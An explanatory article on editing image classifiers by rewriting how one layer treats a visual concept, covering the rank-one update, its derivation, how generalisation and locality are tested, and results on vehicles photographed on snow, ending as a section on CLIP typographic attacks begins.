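# Editing image classifiers by rewriting how they treat a visual concept, and whether the edits generalise

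## What a concept edit is, and what it means for one to generalise

Concept editing changes how a trained image classifier responds to one thing that can appear in pictures, such as a road, a wheel or a printed word. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions of numbers set during training. An edit alters a small share of those weights, usually using one or a few example pictures, in the hope that the change carries over to other pictures.

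The field's standard example is vehicles on snow-covered roads, which classifiers tend to recognise less reliably than vehicles on bare asphalt. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, tried to fix this using a single photograph of a police van. They replaced the road in the photograph with a snow texture, then changed one part of the classifier so that it would treat the snowy road as it had treated the bare one.

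The weakness comes from the training photographs. Few of them show ordinary vehicles in snow, so a classifier can learn the shortcut that a vehicle in snow is a snowplough, and then mislabel a bus in snow. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, still used this error as their motivating case four years later. The usual remedy is to collect better photographs and train further, but Santurkar and colleagues raised two objections. First, the photographs can be hard to get. For example, correcting a classifier that associates cows with grass requires pictures of cows somewhere else. Second, data specify the wanted behaviour only indirectly, since classifiers learn unintended rules even from carefully chosen collections.

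### The parts of a classifier that an edit touches

Most of the experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the common benchmark. Its photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one by hand with one of 1,000 classes. A photograph of a school bus is labelled "school bus", and the road under the bus has no label, although a classifier can still use it as a clue. In this field a concept is any part or aspect of a picture that people can name, such as the road, whether or not it is also a class.

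A classifier works through a picture in layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. The list of numbers that stands for a picture, or for one position in it, at a given depth is a feature vector. The last layer, called the head, turns the final feature vector f(x) of a picture x into one score per class:

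z(x) = W f(x) + b

Here W is a matrix with one row for each class, and b holds one constant for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the picture and outputs a grid of feature vectors, one per position. A change to the filters' weights therefore affects a road in the corner of the picture the same way as a road in the middle. VGG16 and ResNet-50, which appear often in the editing literature, are both convolutional networks.

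Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the newer design, the vision transformer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors. The network then alternates between attention layers, which mix information across all patches, and small feedforward networks, which process each patch separately. One extra vector, the class token, collects the information the head uses. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that convolutional layers have a picture's two-dimensional neighbourhood structure built in, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all of it from data. After a few attention layers, the vector for a patch of road can hold information about the vehicle standing on it, so it is less obvious which vectors an edit to "road" should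 target. Deep convolutional layers have the same problem, but there the information spreads outward through neighbouring positions.

Unlike both kinds of ImageNet classifier, OpenAI's CLIP has no fixed list of classes. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, and a user classifies a picture by using CLIP to compare it with class names written as text.

The standard way to change any of these networks is fine-tuning, which means training the network further on new labelled images by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is local if it changes one layer and global if it changes many. It is hard to predict how far its effects will generalise. Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a network fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels would also recognise scooters and trucks with wooden wheels, and nothing in the procedure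 guarantees that it would.

### Rewriting a representation and relabelling a concept

"Changing what a classifier associates with a concept" can mean two different operations, and success looks different for each.

The snow edit rewrites the network's representation of a snowy road, using a pair of images (x, x′) called an exemplar. The first image, x, is the original photograph, and x′ is a copy in which the researcher has restyled only the concept, in this case by making the road snowy. The researcher runs both images through the network as far as one chosen layer. At each position, the feature vector entering that layer is the key and the one leaving it is the value. The edit changes the layer's weights so that the keys from the snowy road in x′ produce the values from the bare road in x.

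Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *Edit at your own risk*. Let f≤l be the first l layers of the network, x the original image and x′ the altered one. If f≤l(x′) = f≤l(x), then the remaining layers, which have not changed, must give both images the same prediction. This reasoning does not use class labels. A fire truck on snow should be classified as a fire truck and a scooter as a scooter, because the layers after the edited one receive what they would have received on a dry road. But even a perfect edit of this kind only restores the prediction for the unaltered image, including a wrong one. If the network classified the scooter as a moped on a dry road, it will do the same on snow.

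Relabelling moves a concept directly to another class. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, define such a request as moving a concept s from its currently predicted class y to a destination class t while leaving every other prediction unchanged. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has many bird species but only two classes, and a request might move a single species from one class to the other. The request comes with a few support images, labelled with the class they should now get, and a set of reference images, labelled with the predictions that should not change. Because these labels define the task, the network may go on representing the bird exactly as before, and it can be enough to change the head so that features typical of the species count towards t and against y.

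Whether an edit should spread from one class to others depends on the edit. The snowy road edit is meant to spread, so an exemplar with a police van should also help the classifier recognise fire trucks and scooters on snow, each as its own class. When a species is relabelled, spread is an error because all other species should keep their labels. If the edit uses labels, exemplars from a single class can make the two operations hard to distinguish. For example, if every snowy training picture is labelled "police van", the labels alone don't show whether the classifier should ignore snow or treat it as a sign of a police van.

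Other methods fall between the two. Kim and Do shift the feature vectors of a whole class, which changes a representation, but class labels specify the change. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, start from one misclassified picture and its correct label. They object that to rewrite a restyled concept, the user must know what the new concept is, where it is in the picture and which familiar concept it should map to. In practice, a user often knows only that the answer was wrong.

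### The tests an edit can face

Yang and colleagues give general definitions of three requirements for an edited classifier. Reliability requires it to return the correct class y for an editing example x. Generalisation requires it to return the correct class y′ for any neighbouring image x′, even though the edit did not use that image. Locality requires its output to stay the same for every image outside the neighbourhood.

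Whether an edit generalises depends largely on what counts as a neighbour, and the definition is loose. Two images are neighbours if they are semantically similar, "such as belonging to the same category or subpopulation". For a restyled concept, the natural neighbourhood is every picture that contains the concept in its new style. Researchers approximate this with a series of tests on images that differ increasingly from the exemplars.

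The test most similar to the edit itself uses new images of the target class, the class that supplied the exemplars. For the snow edit, these would be other police vans on the same artificial snow. Since only the photograph differs, an edit could pass this test by changing how the network treats police vans rather than snow.

Testing the edit on other classes that contain the concept rules out that possibility. If the classifier also improves on fire trucks and scooters on snow, the edit has changed how it treats the road. The test makes sense only where the concept is separate from the object that the class names. If a researcher restyles every dog, people may be unable to tell a terrier from a poodle, and an edit that treats a restyled dog as a terrier cannot be expected to help with poodles. Santurkar and colleagues removed such combinations of concept and class by hand, but Brown and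 colleagues, who reused the approach, did not.

A further test changes the texture. "Wooden" covers many grains and colours, and an edit might respond only to the wood texture used in its exemplars. Santurkar and colleagues gathered three images for each style, used one to make the exemplars and kept two for testing. They could apply the new textures to both the target class and other classes, so the tests can be combined and do not follow a strict order.

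When an edit is made using a synthetic image, the next test is whether it generalises to real photographs. Restyling lays a texture over a marked region, while real snow also changes the light, hides the lower part of the wheels and settles on the vehicle. Researchers can compare a synthetic image with its unaltered original to see whether the restyling caused an error. A photograph of a bus in a snowstorm has no matching version on dry asphalt, so researchers can only compare accuracy before and after the edit.

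The last test uses distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model was trained or edited on and those it is later used on. Brown and colleagues distinguish two uses of it. Blurring photographs from all ImageNet classes shows whether the edit has made the classifier more fragile at its ordinary task, while blurring photographs of vehicles on snow shows whether the edit still works. An edit could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

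Three variants of ImageNet supply most of the shifted images:

- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, consists of ImageNet's own validation photographs after a program has degraded them with 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, among them paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and toys.
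- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, which the researchers kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.

*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still listed all three among its datasets. These datasets measure how well a classifier does its ordinary task, so researchers who want to test an edit under the same conditions have to apply the corruptions to pictures of the edited concept themselves. ImageNet-C includes a corruption called "snow", but it imitates falling snow that obscures the view, not a snow-covered road.

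### Why a held-out image may not be very new

A held-out image plays no part in making the edit, but it can still closely resemble the images that do. Santurkar and colleagues made their synthetic exemplars and synthetic test images with the same two kinds of program: a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to a concept, and a style-transfer network, which repaints them. Any traces these programs leave, such as a ragged border around the road, will appear in both sets. An edit could then correct errors partly by cancelling out the traces, and its score on the synthetic test would overstate how well it handles snow. In the list above, only real photographs provide a check on this.

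The editing and test images can also share classes. Brown and colleagues took ten editing images from each ImageNet class that had enough pictures of the concept, so the editing set contained at least one image from the class of every test image. They acknowledge that this makes their task easier than the original one, where all the exemplars came from a single class. Their synthetic test therefore cannot show whether an edit generalises to classes absent from the editing set.

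The same photographs can even be used for both editing and testing. Brown and colleagues made their editing images from the ImageNet validation set, and ImageNet-C consists of degraded copies of that set. The overlap was small, as an edit used 0.215% of the validation set on average and at most 1.04%, for the concept "person". They still call the overlap undesirable and suggest taking the editing images from elsewhere.

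Scores can also depend, less obviously, on how the settings were chosen. Santurkar and colleagues used 30% of the held-out restyled images to choose the layer and the training settings, and measured success on the other 70%. Brown and colleagues kept whichever edited weights scored best on the editing validation set, so scores on that set are probably somewhat inflated.

### Damage to unrelated images

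An edit can pass every test of generalisation and still be bad if it changes predictions unrelated to the concept. Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves those predictions unchanged.

The result depends heavily on which unrelated images a researcher picks. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, cautions that images drawn uniformly at random may have little in common with the edit. A classifier edited to treat snow differently will probably still recognise a teapot, so a more demanding check uses images that share something with the edit, such as ski slopes after a change to snowy roads.

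Researchers also measure damage in different ways. Some report the change in overall accuracy, in which new errors and accidental corrections cancel out. For relabelling, Ropinski and Kranz instead measure the share of test images of other concepts whose prediction changes, including from one wrong class to another.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a few related images. Santurkar and colleagues found snow in only 246 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, so an edit that caused the classifier to mislabel all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In their synthetic test, they accepted edits that lowered accuracy by up to 0.25 points. In a test set of this size, that is 125 images, or about half the number that contain snow.

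## The rank-one edit: rewriting one association in one layer

The method behind the snow edit comes from work on image generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a new picture. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to change all the pictures a generator produces instead of retouching them one at a time. In one case they pasted a hat onto a horse in one generated picture, marked the heads of four other horses, and changed the weights of one layer. The generator then produced hats on horses of many shapes and poses, although no horse in its training photographs wore one.

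The generators in these experiments had between 18 and 30 million weights. The direct way to make such a change is to keep training all of them until the generator reproduces the altered picture, but a network with that many weights can match a few examples without learning a rule that applies to other pictures. Bau and colleagues therefore restricted the change to one layer, and within it to one or a few directions. In a blog post about the paper, Bau (2020) called generalisable editing "elusive" and wrote that most ideas for it do not work.

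### A layer as a memory

The permitted direction comes from a model of memory that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described independently in the 1970s. A linear associative memory is a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors, each pair consisting of a key k and a value v. Multiplying the matrix by a key retrieves the value:

v = Wk

Retrieval is exact if the keys all have length one and are at right angles to one another. W can then be the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, with one term for each pair, and adding a term stores another pair. Multiplying this sum by k₁ leaves only v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the dot product of k₁ with any other key is 0.

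A space of n dimensions has room for only n vectors at right angles, however. A layer with 512 inputs could store 512 pairs without error, but it receives a key from every position in every picture. Its keys inevitably overlap, so the memory can return only approximate values. The usual compromise is the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all the pairs:

W₀ = the W that minimises Σ |vᵢ − Wkᵢ|²

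On their project page, Bau and colleagues hypothesise that each layer of a trained generator works as an optimal memory of this kind. A key stands for a meaningful context, such as the top of a tower, and its value determines what the generator draws there. They found that one key tended to match similar places in different pictures. When they passed a small patch of features through the rest of the generator on its own, the patch usually produced the same object as in the full picture.

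Applying this idea to a convolutional layer requires rearranging its weights into a matrix, which doesn't change what the layer computes. In a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, a key at one position affects the outputs at nine positions, so its value consists of 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. The matrix therefore has 2,304 rows and 512 columns.

The derivation below holds whether or not training made the layer an optimal memory. Let vᵢ be the linear layer's output for kᵢ before the edit. The original matrix then fits these pairs exactly, and the squared error of a new matrix on them measures how far the edit has changed the layer's existing outputs. Minimising that error keeps the change as small as possible.

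### Deriving the update

Let K be the matrix whose columns are the old keys, and V the matrix whose columns are the old values. The second-moment matrix C = KKᵀ sums the product of each key with itself, and so records which directions the layer's keys commonly use. The edit assigns a new value v* to a key k*. The derivation has five steps:

1. The original weights minimise |V − WK|². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives W₀C = VKᵀ.
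2. The new weights W₁ must satisfy W₁k* = v*. Many matrices do, and the edit takes the one with the smallest squared error on the old pairs.
3. The standard tool for minimising under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ with one entry for each output. The quantity to minimise becomes ½|WK − V|² − Λᵀ(Wk* − v*). Setting its derivative to zero gives W₁C = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ.
4. Subtracting the equation in step 1 leaves (W₁ − W₀)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying on the right by its inverse gives W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
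5. Putting this result into W₁k* = v* and solving for Λ gives Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The change to the weights is the product of one column, Λ, and one row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so it is a rank-one matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same vector, d = C⁻¹k*. The convolutional layer described above has almost 1.2 million weights, but once d is fixed, only the 2,304 entries of Λ are left to choose.

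The new value v* is used in step 5 but not in computing d, so the key and the usual key statistics determine which inputs the edit affects, and in what proportion, while v* determines how the outputs change. Turning domes into trees and turning the same domes into spires would use the same direction d. C is the same for every edit to a layer, so a researcher can compute it once and store it.

The update includes C⁻¹ because keys overlap. If d were just k*, the edit would disturb every old key that overlaps with k*, including many ordinary ones. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k* that lie along heavily used directions and leaves more weight on the unusual parts. This resembles whitening, a standard way to rescale data so that all directions are equally common. Feucht (2026), in the informal explainer *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, points out that whitening often uses the inverse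 square root of C, and wonders why the update contains the full inverse only once. The full inverse appears because the edit's effect on an incoming key k depends on dᵀk, which compares k* with k. Splitting C⁻¹ into two square roots applies one to each key, so dᵀk is the dot product of the two keys after whitening both.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the same update to language models under the name ROME, for rank-one model editing. *CounterMoral* (2026) included ROME in a comparison of ways to edit language models' moral judgements.

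### A worked example

In a small example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the identity matrix as its weights W₀, so it returns every key unchanged. Its old keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1). Summing kkᵀ over these keys gives C = diag(4, 1), whose diagonal entries count the keys in each direction. The layer currently maps the key k* = (1, 1) to itself, and the edit should make it return v* = (2, 1) instead.

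The direction is C⁻¹k* = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1). The layer's current output falls short of the new value by (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The dot product of the direction and k* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and dividing the shortfall by this gives Λ = (0.8, 0). The weight change therefore has rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0), and the edited matrix W₁ has rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0, 1). Multiplying W₁ by (1, 1) gives (2, 1), as required.

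Each of the four common keys used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1.2, 0), a squared error of 0.04. The rare key used to return (0, 1) and now returns (0.8, 1), a squared error of 0.64. The total damage is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8.

Without C, the direction would be k*. Dividing the shortfall by 2 would give Λ = (0.5, 0), and the edited matrix would have rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). This matrix also maps (1, 1) to (2, 1), so the requested edit succeeds. But the output for every old key is off by 0.5, so the total squared error is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

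In general, the least possible damage is the squared length of the shortfall divided by dᵀk*, which here is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The divisor is larger when k* points in a less common direction, so rewriting an unusual key does less damage. For the same shortfall, the minimum damage would be 1 for the key (0, 1) and 4 for the common key (1, 0).

Using C lowered the total damage but raised the damage to the rare key from 0.25 to 0.64. This matters for the snow edit because few ImageNet pictures contain snow, so they contribute little to C. The formula therefore gives little weight to changes in how the layer treats snow in general, including on ski slopes and around sled dogs, where the old treatment may have been correct. The edit that does the least damage on average can still concentrate that damage on the pictures most closely related to it.

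### Layers that are not linear, and edits with several keys

Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. They may add a constant to each output, set negative outputs to zero and rescale the result. Writing the whole layer as f(k; W), no formula gives the Λ that makes f(k*; W₁) equal to v*. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d from the linear derivation and search for Λ by gradient descent:

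Λ = the Λ that minimises |v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)|

They justify keeping d by arguing that the non-linear steps come after the multiplication, so they affect only the outputs, while d concerns how the weights act on their inputs. The argument is reasonable, but the proof of least damage no longer holds. The search for Λ uses only the error on k*, so only the choice of direction protects other keys.

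A second procedure, projected gradient descent, adjusts all the weights of the layer freely but regularly removes any part of the change that lies outside the permitted directions. In the paper's main experiments, it did this every 10 steps in a run of 2,001 steps.

A hat or a road covers many positions, each with its own key. Bau and colleagues can give every key its own direction, which makes the change higher rank, or reduce the keys to one or a few directions. To reduce them, they whiten the selected keys, find the directions that carry most of the information, keep as many as they want, and transform those back. In their interface, the user pastes the desired object into one picture and then marks similar places in several others. The pasted object determines the new values. The marked places determine the direction, so the choice of places largely controls how the edit generalises.

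### Results on image generators

Published comparisons show the effect of restricting the edit's direction. Bau and colleagues edited StyleGANv2, a widely used generator, to produce more smiling faces, and edited a version trained on churches to replace domes with spires or trees. They measured each edit on 10,000 generated pictures. A separate classifier counted smiling faces, which made up 78.4% before the edit. A segmentation network measured the share of dome pixels that changed to the requested object. A perceptual distance, on which 0 means no visible difference, measured unwanted change outside the edited region.

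| Method | Smiling faces | Unwanted change | Domes to spires | Unwanted change | Domes to trees | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted directions, projected gradient descent | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Restricted directions, Λ optimised directly | 87.4% | 0.14 | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| Directions taken from a single image | 82.1% | 0.05 | 90.1% | 0.04 | 39.7% | 0.03 |
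| One layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Editing a single layer without constraining the direction caused roughly seven to fifteen times as much unwanted change as the main method. It produced more smiles but changed fewer domes. Taking the direction from several pictures instead of one helped in all three cases, most of all with trees. That fits the idea that one picture gives an imperfect sample of the key for a concept.

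A rank-one edit could also generalise beyond its target example. The church generator sometimes drew text resembling stock-photo watermarks. Among 1,000 pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 at the bottom. An earlier technique, which switched off the 30 internal units most related to text, removed all the marks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Bau and colleagues took the direction from ten annotated pictures and used one successful removal by the earlier technique as the target. Their rank-one edit left no visible watermarks in either place.

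Examples of other concepts did not share a single direction in the layer, so editing them took more than one. Removing glasses from faces took a rank-three edit, which still left the side arms of some glasses and the distortion from their lenses. Changing domes to spires and removing trees in front of buildings each used a rank-ten edit.

All these pictures came from the generator being edited, with its usual range of poses, lighting and backgrounds. The results show that an edit can carry over to new pictures from the same source, but they include no test equivalent to editing a classifier with synthetic pictures and then testing it on real photographs.

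### From generators to classifiers

Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers, and their published code reuses parts of the generator code. A classifier outputs no image for a user to paste the wanted result into, so the new values come from the unaltered photograph in the exemplar.

To edit layer l with an exemplar (x, x′), where x′ is the restyled copy, the procedure is as follows:

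1. Run x′ through the first l − 1 layers and record the feature vector at each position. These vectors are the keys.
2. Run x through the first l layers and record the output at each position. These outputs are the new values.
3. Use a mask, which marks the pixels of the road, to find the positions that contain the concept.
4. Derive the direction d from the keys at those positions and the second-moment matrix C.
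5. Adjust Λ by gradient descent until the edited layer turns the keys from x′ into the values from x, as closely as one direction allows.
6. Store the new weights. The classifier has the same structure as before and needs neither the exemplar nor the mask when it classifies new pictures.

The two pictures must match position by position. Because x′ differs from x only in the restyled region, the key at each position in one pairs with the value at the same position in the other. Two unrelated photographs, one of a van on snow and one of a van on asphalt, would not provide such pairs, so the method depends on restyling or careful manual editing.

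With several exemplars, the procedure pools the relevant positions and computes a single change to fit them all. More exemplars can add variety in the shape of the road, the camera angle and the surroundings. But if they all come from the target class, they still share the features typical of that class.

The procedure uses no class labels, so it doesn't directly reward the model for treating snow as a sign of the target class, as fine-tuning can. It can still bias the model towards the target class by accident, because all its keys and values come from pictures of that class.

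### Settings and their effects

The choice of layer affects what a key can represent. Early in a convolutional network, a feature vector describes a small area of the image and mostly records edges, colours and simple textures. Later vectors cover larger areas and correspond more closely to objects and scenes. Santurkar and colleagues found that edits to later layers worked better. This makes sense when the aim is to get the classifier to treat a snowy road as a road, since an early layer may have no features that separate roads from other grey surfaces.

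Later layers also mix information about the road with information about the vehicle, and their grid is coarse. In VGG16, the last convolutions work on 14 by 14 positions for a standard picture, so each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels and often covers parts of both the wheel and the road. The preference for late layers also doesn't hold in every case. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer varied with the fault being repaired. For generators, Bau and colleagues had favoured middle layers, where features at neighbouring positions depended least on one another.

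ResNets need an additional rule because of their skip connections. Each ResNet block passes its input through several convolutions, then adds the result to a copy of the input that the skip connection carries around them. Santurkar and colleagues edit only the last convolution before this addition, so no later convolution in the block alters the rewritten value. But the skip connection still carries features of the snowy road around the edit. Even if the edit makes the convolution's output for the snowy picture match that for the dry one perfectly, the block's total output for the two pictures can still differ. VGG16 has no skip connections, so it does not have this problem.

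They computed C from ImageNet's test images, which requires no labels, and searched for Λ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They used the same images to check that an edit had not reduced overall accuracy, which may have made the edits look slightly safer than they would be on other images. Computing C also takes extra computation. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, mention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, but add that a least-squares solver can find C⁻¹k* without inverting the whole matrix.

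Santurkar and colleagues also tested the edit without the rank limit. When the layer's weights could change in any direction, the edit overfitted the few exemplars. This agrees with the results on generators, where the same freedom caused much more unwanted change. The test does not show that C⁻¹k* is the best direction to allow, and Brown and colleagues later found that a low-rank edit that ignored C was competitive.

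The original method uses a mask so that only the positions of the concept constrain the edit, and C alone protects everything else. Santurkar and colleagues also tried constraining the whole image, requiring every position in x′ to give the value from the same position in x. Somewhat unexpectedly, the whole-image version corrected more errors.

They attribute this to the extra positions acting as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. The sky and the body of the van are the same in both pictures, so the constraints at those positions push the layer to keep its existing outputs. C provides similar protection averaged over all of ImageNet, while the whole-image constraints apply it to the things that appear beside the road. The whole-image constraints may also help for another reason. In a late layer, snow on the road affects the feature vectors at nearby positions, including some on the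 vehicle. A mask drawn around the road leaves those vectors uncorrected, while constraints on the whole image include them.

If the second explanation is right, part of the benefit comes from repairing features of the vehicle, which is always of the target class in the exemplars. The edit would then be less specific to "snowy road" than it was meant to be in the original method.

### Which new images the edit changes

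For a linear layer, the algebra determines the effect on any new key exactly. The edit changes the layer's output for a key k by

(W₁ − W₀)k = s(k) × (v* − W₀k*), where s(k) = dᵀk / dᵀk*

The full correction, v* − W₀k*, is the difference between the new and old values for k*. Each key k receives a share s(k) of it, which is 1 for the edited key k* and 0 for a key that has no overlap with k* after whitening.

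In the worked example, the full correction is (1, 0). The key (0.5, 1) has dᵀk = 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, and dividing by 1.25 gives a share of 0.9. The key (1, 0.5) is just as far from (1, 1) but has a share of only 0.6, because it differs from k* in the less common direction, which the edit weights more heavily. The key (1, −1) has a share of −0.6, so the edit moves its output in the opposite direction. The effect therefore fades gradually with distance from k*, where distance is measured after allowing for C.

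This is the reason to expect a single exemplar to help with other pictures. If snow under another police van produces almost the same key, the edited layer will apply almost the same correction, wherever the road appears in the picture. If the layer is non-linear, the shares hold only before its later steps, but the weight change still acts through dᵀk.

The derivation starts from a key vector k* and does not show that a concept has only one key direction. Whether k* stands for "snowy road", "snow near a police van" or "white area with this grain" depends on what the network has learned. Suppose the key for snow under a police van is the sum of a snow part and a van part, and the key for snow under a fire truck is the sum of the same snow part and a truck part. If all three parts have the same length and are orthogonal after whitening, snow under a fire truck gets half of the change the edit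 makes at k*. A police van on bare asphalt also gets half, although it needs no correction.

Adding more police vans would not help, since every exemplar would still contain the van part. If the exemplars came from four vehicle classes instead, averaging their keys would keep the snow part at full size and reduce each vehicle part to a quarter. The share for a new vehicle on snow would rise to 0.8, and the share for a police van on asphalt would fall to 0.2. Real features do not separate this cleanly, but the calculation shows how an edit can partly succeed on other classes while disturbing its own target class.

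Texture and lighting raise the same difficulty. Fresh snow, grey slush and blue snow at dusk may produce keys that point in rather different directions, as glasses did in the face generator. A style that was rare or absent in the pictures used to compute C also causes problems. Yang and colleagues argue in the same 2026 paper that a key partly outside the span of the usual keys cannot be separated cleanly from them.

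A well-aligned key may still get the wrong correction. For every key, the edit adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − W₀k*, to the layer's output, and the exemplars determine that vector. If snow changes the features under a scooter differently from those under a van, even a share of 1 will not restore the layer's output for the scooter on a dry road.

A classifier does not need perfect features to give the right answer. If it scored a bus only slightly higher as "snowplough" than as "bus", half the correction may be enough, but a wide gap may require nearly all of it. The share of errors that an edit corrects therefore depends on both how well the keys align and how close the original scores were.

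## Two tests on real photographs: vehicles on snow and the word "iPod"

In 2021, Santurkar and colleagues tested their editing method on real photographs of vehicles on snowy roads and of household objects with a paper label reading "iPod". Each edit used a single exemplar.

### Vehicles on snow

The snow edit changed one layer of a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, using the police van on artificial snow as its exemplar. To test the edit, the researchers chose seven other ImageNet classes whose pictures often include roads, and searched Flickr for photographs of each on snow. They collected about 20 per class, except for traffic lights, where they found only nine. Unlike the exemplar, these roughly 130 photographs show real snow and objects of other classes.

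The photographs that the edit corrected include a racing car that VGG16 had labelled as an amphibious vehicle, a motor scooter it had labelled as a snowmobile, and a car wheel and a traffic light it had labelled as snowploughs. Three of these four wrong labels are for machines built for snow, which fits the explanation that the network had learned to use snow as a clue to the class.

The edit lowered the error rate over the whole set of photographs, but fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not, whether it changed only the chosen layer or that layer and every later one. Santurkar and colleagues chart the results for each class but don't give exact figures.

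The difference probably arises because fine-tuning uses the label "police van" and the edit does not. A network that learns to label every snowy photograph "police van" gets no better at recognising scooters. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning would fail with more data. With twenty snowy photographs from several classes, labelling them all "police van" would fit the training labels much less well.

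Santurkar and colleagues used the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow to check whether the edit harmed the classification of pictures in which snow is a good clue, such as those of skis or sled dogs. VGG16 classified 227 of the 246 correctly (92.27%) before the edit and 224 (91.05%) afterwards, a net loss of three. If the edit caused exactly three new errors and corrected none, the true rate of damage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.5%.

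The 92.27% accuracy is far above VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet as a whole, a little over 70%. Snow may therefore be helping the network classify many of these images, and a network that treated all snow as asphalt would probably have misclassified more than three additional images. The edit may have changed how the network treats snow on roads much more than how it treats snow in general. Alternatively, skis and sled dogs may be easy to recognise without the snow.

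The researchers took the edit's settings from their much larger study of synthetic images and did not tune them on the 130 Flickr test photographs. Tuning on those photographs would probably have inflated the score.

The result also depends on the synthetic study, which included snow among its styles. The researchers already had settings that worked for artificial snow on many classes. Someone who wants to correct a different fault may have no such collection of test images, and would have to guess the settings or tune them on the few photographs available. The comparison with fine-tuning depends on the synthetic study too, where Santurkar and colleagues tried five combinations of learning rate and number of steps for fine-tuning, with rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001. The combination that did best on synthetic images may not be the best for real snow, so fine-tuning might have done somewhat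 better with settings chosen for real snow.

### How much 20 photographs can show

Each photograph accounts for five percentage points of accuracy in a class of 20, and for 11 points in the traffic light class, which has nine. If the true accuracy for a class is 50%, the usual 95% margin of error with 20 photographs is about 22 points either way, so the accuracy measured on one class is weak evidence by itself.

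Comparing the same photographs before and after the edit is more sensitive, because only the photographs whose result changes matter. Suppose the edit only disturbed borderline predictions, so that each change was as likely to be a new error as a correction. The chance that five changes would all go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. For six changes it is 3.1%. To meet the conventional 5% standard, the edit would therefore have to correct at least six photographs in a class if it spoiled none, or eight if it spoiled one. Six corrections would be a gain of 30 percentage points with 20 photographs, and 67 points with the nine traffic lights.

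Combining all the classes makes the test much stronger. Six corrections and no new errors among about 130 photographs would be a gain of less than five percentage points. But this calculation treats the photographs as independent, and photographs of one class tend to succeed or fail together. A more cautious approach counts each class once. If the edit did nothing useful and each class was equally likely to get better or worse, all seven would move in the same direction 1.6% of the time. At least six of the seven would do so 12.5% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence.

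The photographs can therefore support the claim that the edit helps with vehicles on snow in general, but not that it helps scooters more than traffic lights. The test also covers only one edit. A different van or snow texture might have given a better or worse result, and more Flickr photographs would not reveal how much the result varies between exemplars. Santurkar and colleagues released the data for both real-world tests, and other researchers later used the snow data to study edited models under distribution shift.

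### The word "iPod"

The other test concerns a weakness of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. Words in a picture often match its accompanying text, so learning to read was useful. As a result, attaching a written word to an object can change CLIP's answer. Gabriel Goh and colleagues described this in 2021, and researchers now call it a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, quotes Goh's team describing CLIP as "reading first, looking later".

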